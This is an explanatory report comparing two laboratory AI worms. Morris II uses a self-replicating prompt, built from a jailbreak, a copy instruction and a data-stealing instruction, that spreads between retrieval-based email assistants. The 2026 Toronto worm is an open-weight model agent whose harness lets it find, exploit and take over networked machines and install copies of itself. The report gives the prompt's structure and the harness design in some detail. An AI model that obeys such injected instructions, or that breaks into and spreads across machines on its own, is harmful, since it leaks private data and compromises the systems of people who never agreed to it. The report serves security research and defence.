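# The June 2026 autonomous AI worm and the 2024 Morris II worm compared

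## What a computer worm is, and the two experiments compared

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads across a network by copying itself from one machine to the next. The first internet worm dates from 1988, and for decades afterwards programmers wrote every step of a worm in advance. Since 2024 researchers have also built worms that depend on a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Morris II, from March 2024, is a piece of text that AI email assistants copy from one mailbox into another. The Toronto worm, from June 2026, is a program in which a freely downloadable language model works out how to break into each machine it encounters and then installs a copy of the program there. Both are called "AI worms", though they use the model very differently, and both ran only in laboratories.

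### The three tasks of a worm

A computer worm spreads by reaching a new host, gaining control of it and starting a copy of itself there. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026), which introduced the Toronto worm, calls these tasks discovery, exploitation and replication. Each new copy repeats the cycle without further action from the person who released the first one. A *host* is whatever the worm infects. The Toronto worm infects computers and other networked devices, while Morris II infects an email assistant's store of messages.

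A virus also copies itself, but it is embedded in another file or program and usually needs someone to open or run it. A worm is a self-contained program that spreads over a network by itself. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems that also covers worms, uses a strict definition, in which a worm "replicates without human help". In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, the paper that introduced Morris II, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) write only that worms often need no user action, and their examples include ILOVEYOU, which relied on human error to spread in 2000.

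The looser definition suits Morris II better. Its text sits inside an email much as a virus sits inside a file, and it does nothing until an assistant reads it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that "zero-click" in the Morris II paper's title means only that the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link. The assistant must still store, look up and process the message automatically. Cohen and colleagues themselves write of a "computer worm-like chain reaction". Morris II still qualifies as a worm by the three tasks, however: the message arrives in a new mailbox, the assistant's model follows the text inside it as an order, and the model writes an email that carries the text onward.

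In an attack run by a person, the attacker studies each target and picks a method to fit it. Guan and colleagues describe a long-standing trade-off between this tailoring and the number of machines an attack can reach. Expert teams can tailor an attack to a particular system, but this takes so much time and engineering that they have concentrated on valuable targets. A traditional worm reaches far more machines with almost no extra effort, but it tries only the methods its author built in and fails wherever those do not fit.

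### Fixed methods, and what a patch does to them

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker in, an *exploit* is a method of using it, and a *patch* is a software update that fixes it. The 1988 Morris worm, from which Morris II takes its name, had only a few ways to break in. It used a flaw in finger, a service that answered queries about a machine's users, and a debugging feature that many administrators had left on in the mail program sendmail. It also guessed weak passwords and spread between machines that accepted one another's logins. It could infect only two families of computer, both running versions of the Unix operating system. It still disabled a tenth of the internet, according to Urgent Communications' *Zero-click GenAI worm spreads malware, poisoning models*, though the internet was then very small and the figure comes from a rough estimate. Once administrators had closed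 those few openings, the worm could no longer spread.

WannaCry spread in 2017 through a flaw in Windows file-sharing software. Guan and colleagues recount that it encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had issued a patch about two months earlier that blocked this route of infection, but many organisations had not installed it. The first wave stalled when a security researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before running, which switched it off. NotPetya used the same flaw later that year and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

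A fixed set of methods can be large. Some worms carry several exploits, and Guan and colleagues mention Metasploit, a toolkit that people can script to try many exploits in turn. By their account, such a program cannot interpret ambiguous evidence or devise a new sequence of steps from what it has just observed. This matters most for weaknesses with no standard form, such as badly set permissions or a logic error in a company's own website, because the way in depends on the particular machine. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the work, likewise said in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that worms before AI could only follow certain instructions from their designer.

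Patching, the usual remedy for worms, is less effective against both AI worms, for different reasons. Fortune's *a new ai powered computer worm* (2026) explains that patching any one flaw does not stop the Toronto worm, because the model can look for a different one on the next machine. Each of those flaws is still ordinary and fixable. Morris II does not need a software flaw of that sort. It relies on language models' readiness to follow instructions, which is also what makes them useful, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* concludes that no patch can remove a weakness of this kind.

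### Language models, injected instructions and agents

A *language model* takes in text and produces a likely continuation, a fragment at a time. Training on very large amounts of text sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. *Inference* means running the trained model. Each run uses computing power, usually on a graphics processor (GPU), and somebody has to supply that power, so inference strongly affects the cost of an AI worm.

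Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on servers they control and sell access, so they can refuse a request or cut off a customer. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's servers. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model so that the worm could carry its own model and not depend on a company that could notice the misuse and stop it.

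A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any accompanying documents all as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are data. *Prompt injection* exploits this weakness by placing text in the model's input that the model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model will read while working, such as an email or a web page. *AgentWorm* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread among AI agents, classifies indirect prompt injection as a fundamental vulnerability of language models that use tools.

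Morris II has more in common with the 1988 worm than its name. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* identified the shared problem as "data overlapping with control". In the finger flaw, an over-long query spilled into memory that controlled the program, and the machine ran part of the query as code. Prompt injection causes the same confusion between data and instructions, using plain English text. Unlike an ordinary injection, the Morris II prompt is a *self-replicating prompt*, which makes the model repeat the prompt in its output and carry out an added harmful instruction.

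In an email assistant, such a prompt reaches the model through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which means looking up stored documents similar to a request and giving them to the model as context. Assistants use RAG because a model's training doesn't cover a particular person's correspondence. In the usual arrangement, as Cohen and colleagues describe it, software converts each stored message into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, and keeps the embeddings in a database. When a request comes in, the software converts it too, scores the stored messages by how closely their embeddings match the request's, and passes the best matches to the model along with the request. A stranger's message can therefore reach the model long after it arrived, just because it resembles what the user is now writing about.

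The Toronto worm instead uses an *agent*, a language model that acts in repeated steps through software tools. The model proposes an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input before it proposes the next action. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. Earlier studies had dismissed small open-weight models as too weak to pose a serious hacking threat. Guan and colleagues think those models mostly lacked information, so they built a harness to supply it.

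### Who built the two worms, and when

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi posted the first Morris II paper in March 2024, listing their institutions as Cornell Tech in New York, the Technion in Haifa and the software company Intuit. They revised it in January 2025, listing only the Technion and Intuit. The peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025), appeared later that year at ACM CCS, a leading academic conference on computer security. Its subtitle changed from one about "unleashing" worms to one about preventing their spread. The abstract on Cohen's page for the paper calls the worm RAGworm, and the Toronto team cites it under that name. Morris II and RAGworm are one line of work, but the measurements differ between versions, so any figure for the worm's spread should be cited with its version.

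The Toronto worm has six authors: Jonas Guan, Tom Blanchard, Hanna Foerster, Hengrui Jia, Gabriel Huang and Nicolas Papernot, whose laboratory led the project. Four of them, including Papernot, work at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research centre. Foerster is at the University of Cambridge and Huang is at the software company ServiceNow. They released the paper as a preprint on 2 June 2026, noting that it was under peer review. In August, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* still cited it as a preprint. On 11 September, the university published an interview with Papernot, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (Pinto, 2026), which directed readers to the laboratory's page about the worm and mentioned no journal or conference. Neither publication indicates that the paper had been revised.

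The teams also differed in what they released. Cohen and colleagues put their code and data online so that others could repeat the experiments. Guan and colleagues held back parts of their method and kept the worm's code within the team, while the university worked on a procedure for giving vetted researchers access. They plan to release the test network, without the worm, when the paper is formally published. Outsiders have had to rely mainly on the team's own description and logs to assess the Toronto worm.

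Neither worm has attacked a real victim. Cohen and colleagues built their own email assistant and filled it with real staff emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, that are now a standard research collection. They did not test the worm on existing products, to avoid the risk of releasing it, and reported their findings to OpenAI, Google and LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications. Guan and colleagues ran their worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and enforced the isolation from outside those machines. They left out features that would have helped the worm hide and informed the Canadian government before publishing.

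### Autonomy, cost and reach

This report compares the worms on autonomy, cost and reach. Autonomy is the share of the choices involved in spreading that the worm makes during the attack, rather than its author beforehand or people along the way. Cost mainly means *marginal cost*, which is what one more infection costs the attacker once the worm has been released. Guan and colleagues put this at zero for the Toronto worm because its victims' machines do the computing. Reach covers which hosts a worm can infect, how many, how quickly, and over how many *generations*. Generations are the copying steps between the first infected host and a given copy, and are usually called hops for Morris II.

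The experiments took place more than two years apart, and language models improved enormously in that time, but the worms also differ in design. Guan and colleagues observe that in the earlier work the language model is mainly the target, or the environment through which the prompt spreads, whereas in their own it is the "attack engine". According to U of T Engineering News, the earlier worm spreads through AI applications, while the Toronto prototype attacks the software underneath, on a much wider range of devices. Some of that extra range comes from the design rather than from better models. Morris II can't infect a network camera, for example, because the camera has no email assistant.

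## How Morris II spread through AI email assistants

Morris II spreads among email assistants that show incoming mail to a language model and act on what the model writes. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated two methods of spreading it in March 2024. In one, the worm's text stays in an assistant's database until a later email prompts the assistant to retrieve it, and the model then copies it into a reply. In the other, an altered image makes the assistant forward an email as soon as it arrives. The January 2025 revision kept only the database method and tested it on a much larger collection of mail.

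### From one mailbox to the next

Suppose an attacker emails Maria, whose assistant answers her routine mail. The email contains a few harmless lines followed by the self-replicating prompt. In the March 2024 sequence, the assistant replies automatically and saves the exchange in its database with the rest of her correspondence, which completes the infection. Maria has not clicked on anything, and her assistant keeps working as before.

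Some days later a colleague, Tom, writes to Maria. Her assistant searches the database for messages that resemble Tom's, and the attacker's email is among the closest matches. The assistant passes these matches and Tom's email to the model to generate a reply. The model answers Tom normally but also follows the attacker's instructions, adding a copy of them and some private details from the other retrieved emails, such as phone numbers and addresses. The assistant sends all of this to Tom. Once Tom's own assistant saves the reply, his mailbox is infected too, and the worm can spread in the same way to people who write to him.

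The attacker takes no part after the first email and does not choose Tom. Cohen and colleagues explain in the revision that the prompt influences only the text the model writes, and the email program decides where that text goes. They had earlier called this kind of spread passive, because one infection does not itself trigger the next. If nobody writes to Maria about anything resembling the attacker's message, the message stays in her database and does nothing.

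The worm spreads only if the database stores the message, a later search finds it, and the model copies the instructions and carries out the harmful one. Storage is certain because the assistant saves new mail automatically. Each of the other steps sometimes fails, and the experiments measured how often.

The revision also covers emails that Maria starts herself. She might ask her assistant to write an email from a subject line or expand a short draft. The assistant searches the database in the same way, and the infected text goes to the recipient. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini already offered these kinds of drafting functions.

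In these cases a person normally sees the text before it is sent. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) distinguishes an "agentic mode", in which the user can edit, discard or approve the assistant's draft, from a "fully agentic mode" without this check. Morris II can spread without human help only in the fully agentic mode. In the agentic mode, Maria has to send the infected draft herself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that some workflows in the revised test require this step. The "zero-click" in the Morris II paper's title therefore fits the automatic replies of March 2024 better than the drafts in the revised test.

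### The self-replicating prompt

Most prompts do not outlast a single use. If someone asks a model to summarise a letter, the output is a summary, and a second model that reads the summary finds no request in it. A self-replicating prompt has the opposite property, which Cohen and colleagues write as

G(x) → x

Here G is the model and x is its input. The arrow means that the model repeats its input as output, so the next model to read that output receives the same instructions.

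In an email, other text surrounds the prompt, and the prompt has to cause some harm as well as copy itself. The form for this case is

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

The sign ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. The prompt x sits between other text, w and y, such as the other retrieved emails and the message awaiting an answer. The model outputs the payload, which is the harmful content, and a new copy of x.

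The revision divides the prompt into a jailbreak (j), an instruction to replicate (r) and an instruction to do something malicious (m):

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

The harmless text before and after the prompt, pre and suf, can change with every email, but j, r and m stay the same. The payload p₂ is whatever the model produces when it carries out m on the victim's mailbox, so the same prompt collects different private details from each victim. The output must also have the same effect on each model that follows, or the worm stops spreading.

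A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its usual restrictions. Cohen and colleagues compare it to privilege escalation, when an intruder in a conventional attack gains administrator rights. Without the jailbreak, the model might ignore the other two instructions, r and m. The attack needs r to spread beyond one bad reply, where an ordinary prompt injection ends, and m to do much damage.

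The authors consider the jailbreak the only part that is hard to write, and people already publicly share jailbreaks online. An attacker can use the malicious instruction to request almost anything an email can contain. Besides stealing private data, the team tried a phishing link, advertising for a supermarket chain and a cowboy persona meant to embarrass the sender. They did this mainly to test whether their guardrail would recognise unfamiliar versions of the worm.

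A self-replicating prompt works like a program that produces another program, whereas an ordinary prompt works like one that produces data. Cohen and colleagues compare the self-replicating prompt to SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for names or search terms. They contrast it with recursive prompting, where a user feeds a model's earlier answers back to it within one session. Each copy of Morris II runs in a new session, usually for a different person.

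The researchers notified Google before publishing, and on 30 January 2024 Google classified the findings as intended behaviour. After further emails, Google's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, asked to meet the researchers to discuss the impact on Gemini and possible remedies.

### Steering the assistant with an image

The image route works on an assistant that lets the model decide what to do with each email. For this route, Cohen and colleagues built an assistant that used a model to classify incoming mail as spam, mail to answer or mail to forward, and then carried out the decision without human approval. This kind of assistant can be vulnerable even if it has no retrieval database.

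The test email was a real Cyber Monday advertisement from the drone maker DJI, which also served as the payload. The assistant used LLaVA, an open-weight model that processes both images and text, and the model classified the original email as spam. The team then made tiny changes to the pixels of the attached picture until the model's output was "forward". The assistant would then send the advertisement to contacts the model identified as likely to be interested, and any recipient's assistant of the same kind would repeat the process.

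Cohen and colleagues call this route active because each infection immediately triggers the next. Unlike in the database route, the model only has to produce a short decision, and the email program's ordinary forwarding function sends the picture on. Nothing in the visible email looks like an instruction.

The team needed LLaVA's parameters to work out the pixel changes, so a real attacker would need a copy of the model behind the target assistant. Cohen and colleagues considered this plausible because few models are in wide use and many can be downloaded. They also suggested that an image made for one model might work on another, but their demonstration used LLaVA both to make the image and to test it. The database route does not require a copy of the model, since an attacker can write the prompt without access to the parameters.

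The researchers also did not measure how often one infected assistant infected another. They reasoned that a forwarded email would certainly arrive, so they studied which contacts the model chose. In 80 runs, they gave LLaVA eight earlier emails in rotating order and recorded which senders it picked. It picked the senders of the first three emails less than 34% of the time and the senders of the last five more than half the time. An email's position in the list therefore strongly affected whether its sender would get the advertisement next. In a separate experiment with ten pictures, the method became less reliable as the team tried to embed longer text. The revision omits images and lists them as future work.

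### The 2024 test with fifty emails

The first test of the database route used 50 real emails from one author's academic account, 25 received and 25 sent. In each run the team removed one received email, added the worm's email to the database, and had Gemini Pro or GPT-4 answer the removed email. They did this for all 25 received emails at ten context sizes (the number of stored emails the assistant passes to the model), from 5 to 50.

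Cohen and colleagues scored each step separately. The *retrieval success rate* is how often the emails the assistant passed to the model included the worm's email. The *replication success rate* is how often the reply contained the worm's instructions word for word. This measure is strict, because a copy with one word changed counted as a failure even though it might still have worked. The *payload success rate* is more lenient, because one genuine phone number or email address in the reply counted as a success.

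The *combined success rate*, which the March 2024 paper calls the propagation rate, estimates how often an email leads to an infected reply. In that paper, the authors multiplied the retrieval rate by the share of replies that contained both the copied prompt and some private data. In the revision, they multiplied the retrieval, replication and payload rates together.

With Gemini Pro, retrieval and copying moved in opposite directions as the context grew:

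| Stored emails passed to the model | Worm's email retrieved | Prompt copied and data leaked, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% |

Retrieval rose with context size mostly because the assistant was passing on more of the database's 50 messages. An assistant that passes on all 50 will always include the worm. One that passes on between 5 and 15 would include a randomly chosen message 10–30% of the time, but the worm's email was included only 5–10% of the time, so it was less likely than an average email to come up in a search. The sample was also small. With 25 emails to answer, a rate of 5–10% means one or two successful retrievals at each context size.

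The fall in copying probably reflects how Gemini Pro handled long inputs. The position of the worm's email made no difference when the context held 10 emails, but it strongly affected success when the context held 30 or 50. This suggests that the model overlooked instructions in some parts of a long text. GPT-4 did not show this effect.

A new infection occurred only if the assistant both retrieved the worm's email and copied it into a reply, so the worm spread best with mid-sized contexts. For Gemini Pro, "Here Comes the AI Worm" estimates one infected reply for every two to five emails received when the context held 20–30 emails, one in 10 to 20 for smaller contexts, and about one in 10 for larger ones. The one-in-two figure looks too high. If the lowest retrieval rate went with the highest copying rate, as the trend suggests, the combined rate was about 16% to 24%, or one email in four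 to six.

GPT-4 also copied the prompt and leaked data every time the context held 5–10 emails. Its results for larger contexts are hard to use because the published ranges overlap, with contexts of 35–50 emails given a success rate of 30–50% in one place and 0–30% in another.

With small contexts, neither Gemini Pro nor GPT-4 invented any private details, but both left out some of the real ones. Gemini Pro's replies contained 60–90% of the email addresses available to it, and GPT-4's contained 30–55%.

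### The Enron test

For the larger test, Cohen and colleagues chose 20 Enron employees at random and took 100 emails from each, half received and half sent. They kept each employee's emails in a separate mailbox and added the worm's email to every mailbox. For each employee, Gemini 1.5 Flash then answered 50 received emails, wrote 50 new emails from subject lines alone, and expanded the text of 50 sent emails, for a total of 3,000 trials. Most people cite a later revision for these results, but *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) had already reported the same experiment in September 2024.

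When the context held 20 emails, the combined success rate was about 20% for both replies and expanded drafts, which the researchers translate into one new host for every five emails. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line. The search found the worm less often in those cases because the worm's email opened with a paragraph about Enron, and the employees' subject lines did not mention the company's name.

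The team also tested five different openings of equal length. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the worm in 77.1% of cases with the paragraph about Enron and in only 19.5% with a friendly note of congratulation. The embedding model made a large difference too. When the assistant retrieved 60% of the mailbox, Google's model retrieved the worm 57.1% of the time and the smallest alternative 19.9%. The company that builds the assistant, not the attacker, normally chooses the embedding model.

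These percentages are less impressive when compared with chance. An assistant that retrieves 70% of a mailbox will include an average email 70% of the time, so the paragraph about Enron gave the worm only a small advantage. Similarly, an assistant that retrieves 20 emails from a mailbox of 100 will include a randomly chosen message about 20% of the time. The worm could therefore achieve its combined rate of 20% without any retrieval advantage, as long as the model followed its instructions almost every time.

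A working mailbox often holds thousands of messages. If the assistant still retrieves only 20 of them, it will retrieve any one message far less often, unless that message closely matches what the owner's correspondents write about. The 20% rate therefore applies to small mailboxes, and the worm could spread much more slowly through real ones.

In a separate experiment on repeated copying, the team placed the worm directly in the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so that retrieval could not fail. For the first ten copies, the model reproduced the prompt and leaked data in more than 90% of runs, whether the context held 10 emails or 100. Gemini Pro had mostly failed to do this with 35 or more emails. The two tests used different prompts and emails, so the newer model may not explain all of the difference. Still, long contexts had given some accidental protection in March 2024, which had largely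 disappeared by September.

The worm copied itself more reliably than it stole data. The team ran a version that collected only email addresses and checked its output against the retrieved mail. With 10 emails in the context, 26% of the addresses in the replies did not appear in that mail, and with 100 emails, 37% did not. Often the model took a person's name from an old thread and made up a plausible address for it.

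### Limits of the tests

The researchers built their own email client based on code from a published tutorial and placed the worm's email in each database by hand. Most of the trials tested a single step, in which one assistant wrote one email. Even in the experiment on repeated copying, the team simulated delivery by treating each output as an email to the next employee. The trials did not cover measures a commercial assistant might use, such as filtering suspicious messages before storing them or checking its drafts for copied instructions.

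In the code repository for the peer-reviewed 2025 version, Cohen and colleagues list a demonstration of the worm running from start to finish on Gemini Workspace, Google's assistant for work email, and another of how many documents Gemini Workspace and Copilot retrieve. The home-made client used in the two preprints therefore casts more doubt on their success rates than on the basic idea. A single end-to-end demonstration does not show how often the attack would succeed on the commercial product.

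Anyone who reads an infected reply can also see that something is wrong with it. The example that Cohen and colleagues print begins with a short, ordinary answer about a gas price, followed by the attacker's instructions and a numbered list of private information. They acknowledge that an attacker could hide the instructions from a human reader, but say the stolen data would remain visible. In the March 2024 version of their paper, they conceded that a person who approves each email can stop the worm, but argued that it is bad practice to rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, however, warns that a hostile sender can extract information from a mailbox even when its owner must approve each draft.

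Morris II is also a poor tool for an attacker who wants to use the stolen data. Maria's private details go to Tom because he happened to write to her, and Tom's go to his next correspondent. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing people by exposing their information to others in the network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the worm has no general command-and-control channel, the link through which conventional malware reports to its operator. In the March 2024 sequence, however, some of Maria's data could go straight back to the attacker, because her assistant automatically answers the attacker's first email and the model that writes the answer has the attacker's instructions in its input. Cohen's team tested only replies to other people's emails.

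## How the June 2026 worm attacks a machine and copies itself

The Toronto worm's model finds a way into the next machine, and ordinary software, not the model, then transfers the worm's files. Morris II, by contrast, reproduces when a model writes the worm's text into an email.

The worm has two parts, a language model and the harness around it. In Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, explains that the model interprets information, suggests which tool to try next and changes course when something fails.

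### A small model with gaps in its knowledge

Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model published in 2025, without further training. They stored its parameters at reduced precision so that the model fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. This hardware requirement is modest by the standards of leading commercial models but far beyond an ordinary office computer. They ran the model on the A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and on a high-end workstation card.

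An infected camera or printer can't run such a model, so it sends its requests to an infected machine that can. In *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports Papernot's comment that a single capable machine is less necessary now that newer research by Anthropic shows a model can run across several cheap devices working together.

The team believes that the information small models lack is largely technical detail. A small model may correctly identify that a website's database will accept injected commands but still fail because it lacks the exact syntax. Larger models hold more of these details in their parameters. If the team is right, a small model can make up much of the difference when other software adds the missing details to its input at the right moment.

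### From a reachable machine to a running copy

The harness divides an attack into eight phases. Two cover discovery, three cover breaking in and gaining administrator control, and three cover replication.

The worm starts with no information about the network's layout, operating systems or weaknesses. It finds out which machines it can reach and chooses one as a target. It then collects details about that machine, such as its operating system and the network services it offers. The model uses these details to generate hypotheses about the machine's possible weaknesses.

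Next, the worm tries to gain a foothold, which means being able to run commands on the target. A foothold often has only the limited rights of an ordinary user account, so the worm then searches the machine for a second weakness that would give it *privileged access*, or administrator-level control. It skips this stage if the foothold already has administrator rights. On 22 of the 33 test machines, the planned route to full control required a second weakness.

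A worm can often copy itself without privileged access, as long as it can download and run a program. Guan and colleagues still required privileged access, because gaining it showed that the worm could plan and complete an attack with several dependent steps. They counted an attempt that gained only ordinary access as a failure.

In the replication phases, the worm checks whether the captured machine has the hardware to run the model. If it does, the worm installs both the model and the agent there. Otherwise it installs only the agent and connects it to a model on another infected machine. In both cases it has to transfer its code, install the software the code depends on, and launch the new copy.

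At the end of each phase, ordinary software checks that the worm has achieved the phase's goal before letting it continue. Otherwise the model might act as though it had administrator rights when it did not. Each phase has a limited number of steps. If the worm uses them up without gaining a foothold or privileged access, it gives up on that machine for now and returns to discovery to pick another.

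### What the harness does for the model

During development, a simpler agent with one set of instructions and free use of every tool failed quickly. Long command output filled the model's input until the agent lost track of its goal. It also did things in the wrong order, such as trying to gain administrator rights on a machine it had not yet entered.

The harness splits the attack into phases because small models are poor at following long, complicated instructions. In each phase, the model gets one goal and only the tools for that goal. The team placed the boundaries between phases where the model tended to go wrong. For example, when the model had to pursue a foothold and administrator rights together, it tried methods that work only from inside the target.

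Small models also lose track of long tasks and repeat attacks that have already failed. The harness therefore splits each decision among several runs of the model. The first drafts a plan. The second compares the plan with the list of commands already tried and removes anything shown not to work. The third, the only one that can affect the target, chooses a tool and uses it. The fourth extracts useful facts from the result, and the fifth judges whether the attack is making progress. If the fifth run finds no progress several times in a row, the harness makes the model switch to a different suspected weakness.

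This arrangement helps even without a more capable model to do the checking, because each run answers a narrower question and receives only the information relevant to it. For example, the run that checks the plan gets the command history without the raw output.

The harness has a memory because a small model can take in only a limited amount of text and makes poor use of the earlier parts. A password found early in an attack may have dropped out of the input by the time the model needs it. The memory has three layers, which cover the whole operation, each target machine and each suspected weakness on that machine. The harness condenses older material and gives each run only the parts it needs.

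Small models make mistakes in code and lose track of which remote session belongs to which machine, so the worm includes ready-made tools for repetitive jobs, such as opening a session or moving a file. The model only has to choose the tool and fill in some details. Other software interprets the results. It can replace a long error page with a short statement that the page does not exist, or note that a target has no internet access so that the model stops trying to download things to it.

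To make up for the model's missing expertise, the harness has a library of written guidance on attack techniques and selects only what fits the current situation. After a database error, for example, it adds guidance on attacking databases. When the model forms a new hypothesis, the harness also searches a collection of documents about known flaws and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The email assistants that Morris II attacks use it too, which is how the worm's text reaches them.

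The copies also share what they find, which makes up for the unreliability of any single attempt. Each copy reserves a target before attacking it, so that copies do not interfere with each other, and a new copy gets the remaining targets from its parent. Copies put passwords in a common store, so a copy attacking one machine can use a login that another has just found elsewhere. If an attack fails, a different copy can try the same machine with new reasoning.

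Guan and colleagues conclude that the design of the harness limits what such an agent can do more than the model's raw ability does. They support this with their experience during development and with earlier research, including Incalmo, an attack system that succeeded in 37 of 40 test networks after its developers reorganised its framework around the stages of an attack. Incalmo, however, relied on large commercial models. Guan and colleagues give no success rate for their own model without the harness, or with one component removed, so their results show that the combination works but not how much each component contributes.

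The harness also contains a good deal of human expertise. People chose the attack guidance, wrote the tools and anticipated many of the errors the model would make. The finding is therefore that a small model can drive a worm when specialists have equipped it for the job. It is less clear how far this limits the worm's independence, because the guidance covers general techniques and the model still has to work out which of them applies to an unfamiliar machine.

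### The test network

The team designed its test network, FakeCorp, to resemble a company's. The network had 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. Twenty-five ran Linux, including five that stood in for machines with powerful graphics processors. Four ran Windows, and the other four represented smart or industrial devices: a printer, a camera, a smart home gateway and a sensor.

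The team planted at least one exploitable weakness in every machine. Some were specific flaws in particular products, listed in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), such as EternalBlue, the Windows file-sharing flaw that WannaCry had used. Others were general kinds of mistake, such as default passwords, badly set permissions and websites that pass a visitor's input to a database unchecked. These fall under a separate scheme, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and can take a different form on every machine.

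The researchers chose the weaknesses from three established references, including the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. They also reused passwords across some machines, so breaking into one could provide the login for another. They gave the worm an ordinary login on two machines, so those machines tested only whether it could gain administrator rights.

The individual weaknesses in FakeCorp were realistic, but a real company network would also contain many well-protected machines, and the worm would have to find the vulnerable ones among them. FakeCorp had no antivirus software, active firewalls or other active defences, and every machine could reach every other. Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs a company that tests organisations' security by attacking them, told Fortune that the monitoring and login barriers in real companies could dramatically alter the outcome.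 The success rates below apply to undefended machines that the team knew to be vulnerable.

The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, starting every run with one copy of the worm on one machine. They left out another run in which they had accidentally included the network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. A setup error made one of the 33 machines impossible to exploit in 10 of the 15 runs, so they calculated the worm's success rate on that machine from the other five.

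The worm logged its own activity, but the log alone was not reliable because a copy can alter its code, including the part that writes the log. After each run, a separate program logged into every machine and looked for traces of infection, such as running worm processes. Another program tested from outside whether the worm had administrator rights. The published rates for privileged access and replication count only successes confirmed by both the logs and these checks.

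The same kind of check cannot establish whether the worm correctly identified a weakness, because that depends on the model's written description, which may be worded quite differently from the team's records. The researchers had another language model compare the two, so the identification rate depends partly on that model's judgement. They also used a language model to sort most of the failures by cause.

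### How often each stage succeeded

In these results, an attempt is one copy of the worm attacking one machine. The worm made 954 attempts across the 15 runs, and about a third ended with a new copy running on the target.

| Stage reached | Attempts | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack begun | 954 | – | 100% |
| Weakness correctly identified | 785 | 82% | 82% |
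| Privileged access gained | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| New copy running | 306 | 88% | 32% |

Guan and colleagues' counts show that the 44% is a share of the 785 attempts in which the worm had already identified the weakness, although they describe it in their text as a rate over all attempts. As a share of all 954 attempts, the rate is 36%. The paper's machine-by-machine results add up to slightly different totals of 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%.

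Elsewhere, the paper reports higher rates of privileged access, 52% for machines with CVE flaws and 55% for those with CWE weaknesses. Like the 44%, these rates count only attempts in which the worm had identified the weakness. They differ from the 44% because the team calculated a success rate for each machine and then averaged those rates, weighting each machine equally.

The worm makes more attempts on difficult machines because its copies skip a machine once one of them has captured it, but keep attacking those they haven't captured. The easiest machine in the test fell in all 15 attempts on it, and the hardest fell once in 54. Pooling the attempts on these two machines gives 16 successes in 69, or 23%, while averaging the two machines' rates gives about 51%. The pooled figure better reflects how often an attempt succeeded during the experiment, and the average better reflects how the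 worm does against a typical machine from this network.

The low pooled success rate mattered less because the worm could retry. On one machine, 10 of 33 attempts succeeded, and those successes appear to have come in 10 different runs, since copies skip machines that the worm already holds. If so, the worm captured this machine in two-thirds of the runs, although fewer than a third of its attempts succeeded. Retries helped little against the hardest machines, two of which the worm captured only once in the whole experiment.

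The worm's similar results for CVE flaws and CWE weaknesses are perhaps the best evidence that it adapts to its targets. With a CVE flaw, the model can often start from published attack code and adjust it to the target. A CWE weakness has no ready-made attack for that machine, so the model has to construct one from general knowledge. The identification rates were also close, at 80% for CVE flaws and 83% for CWE weaknesses. The worm did not depend on Metasploit, the existing toolkit of exploits, either. Once it had identified a weakness, it gained privileged access 53% of the time with Metasploit and 54% without it.

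Results varied more with the kind of attack a machine required. The percentages in this table are averages across machines:

| Main kind of attack | Machines | Weakness identified | Privileged access, once identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining administrator rights on Linux | 4 | 94% | 72% |
| Attacking a network service | 10 | 87% | 63% |
| Attacking a website or web application | 14 | 74% | 49% |
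| Using passwords found elsewhere | 2 | 81% | 34% |
| Gaining administrator rights on Windows | 3 | 77% | 34% |

Guan and colleagues suggest that the worm did best on the kinds of targets most common in public hacking exercises, since developers use these exercises to test and improve AI agents. The exercises mostly involve Linux and well-known network services. Much of the Windows advice in a model's training data is written for people clicking through menus, so the model had to translate it into typed commands. Attacks with reused passwords depended on whether the worm had already found the right password on another machine.

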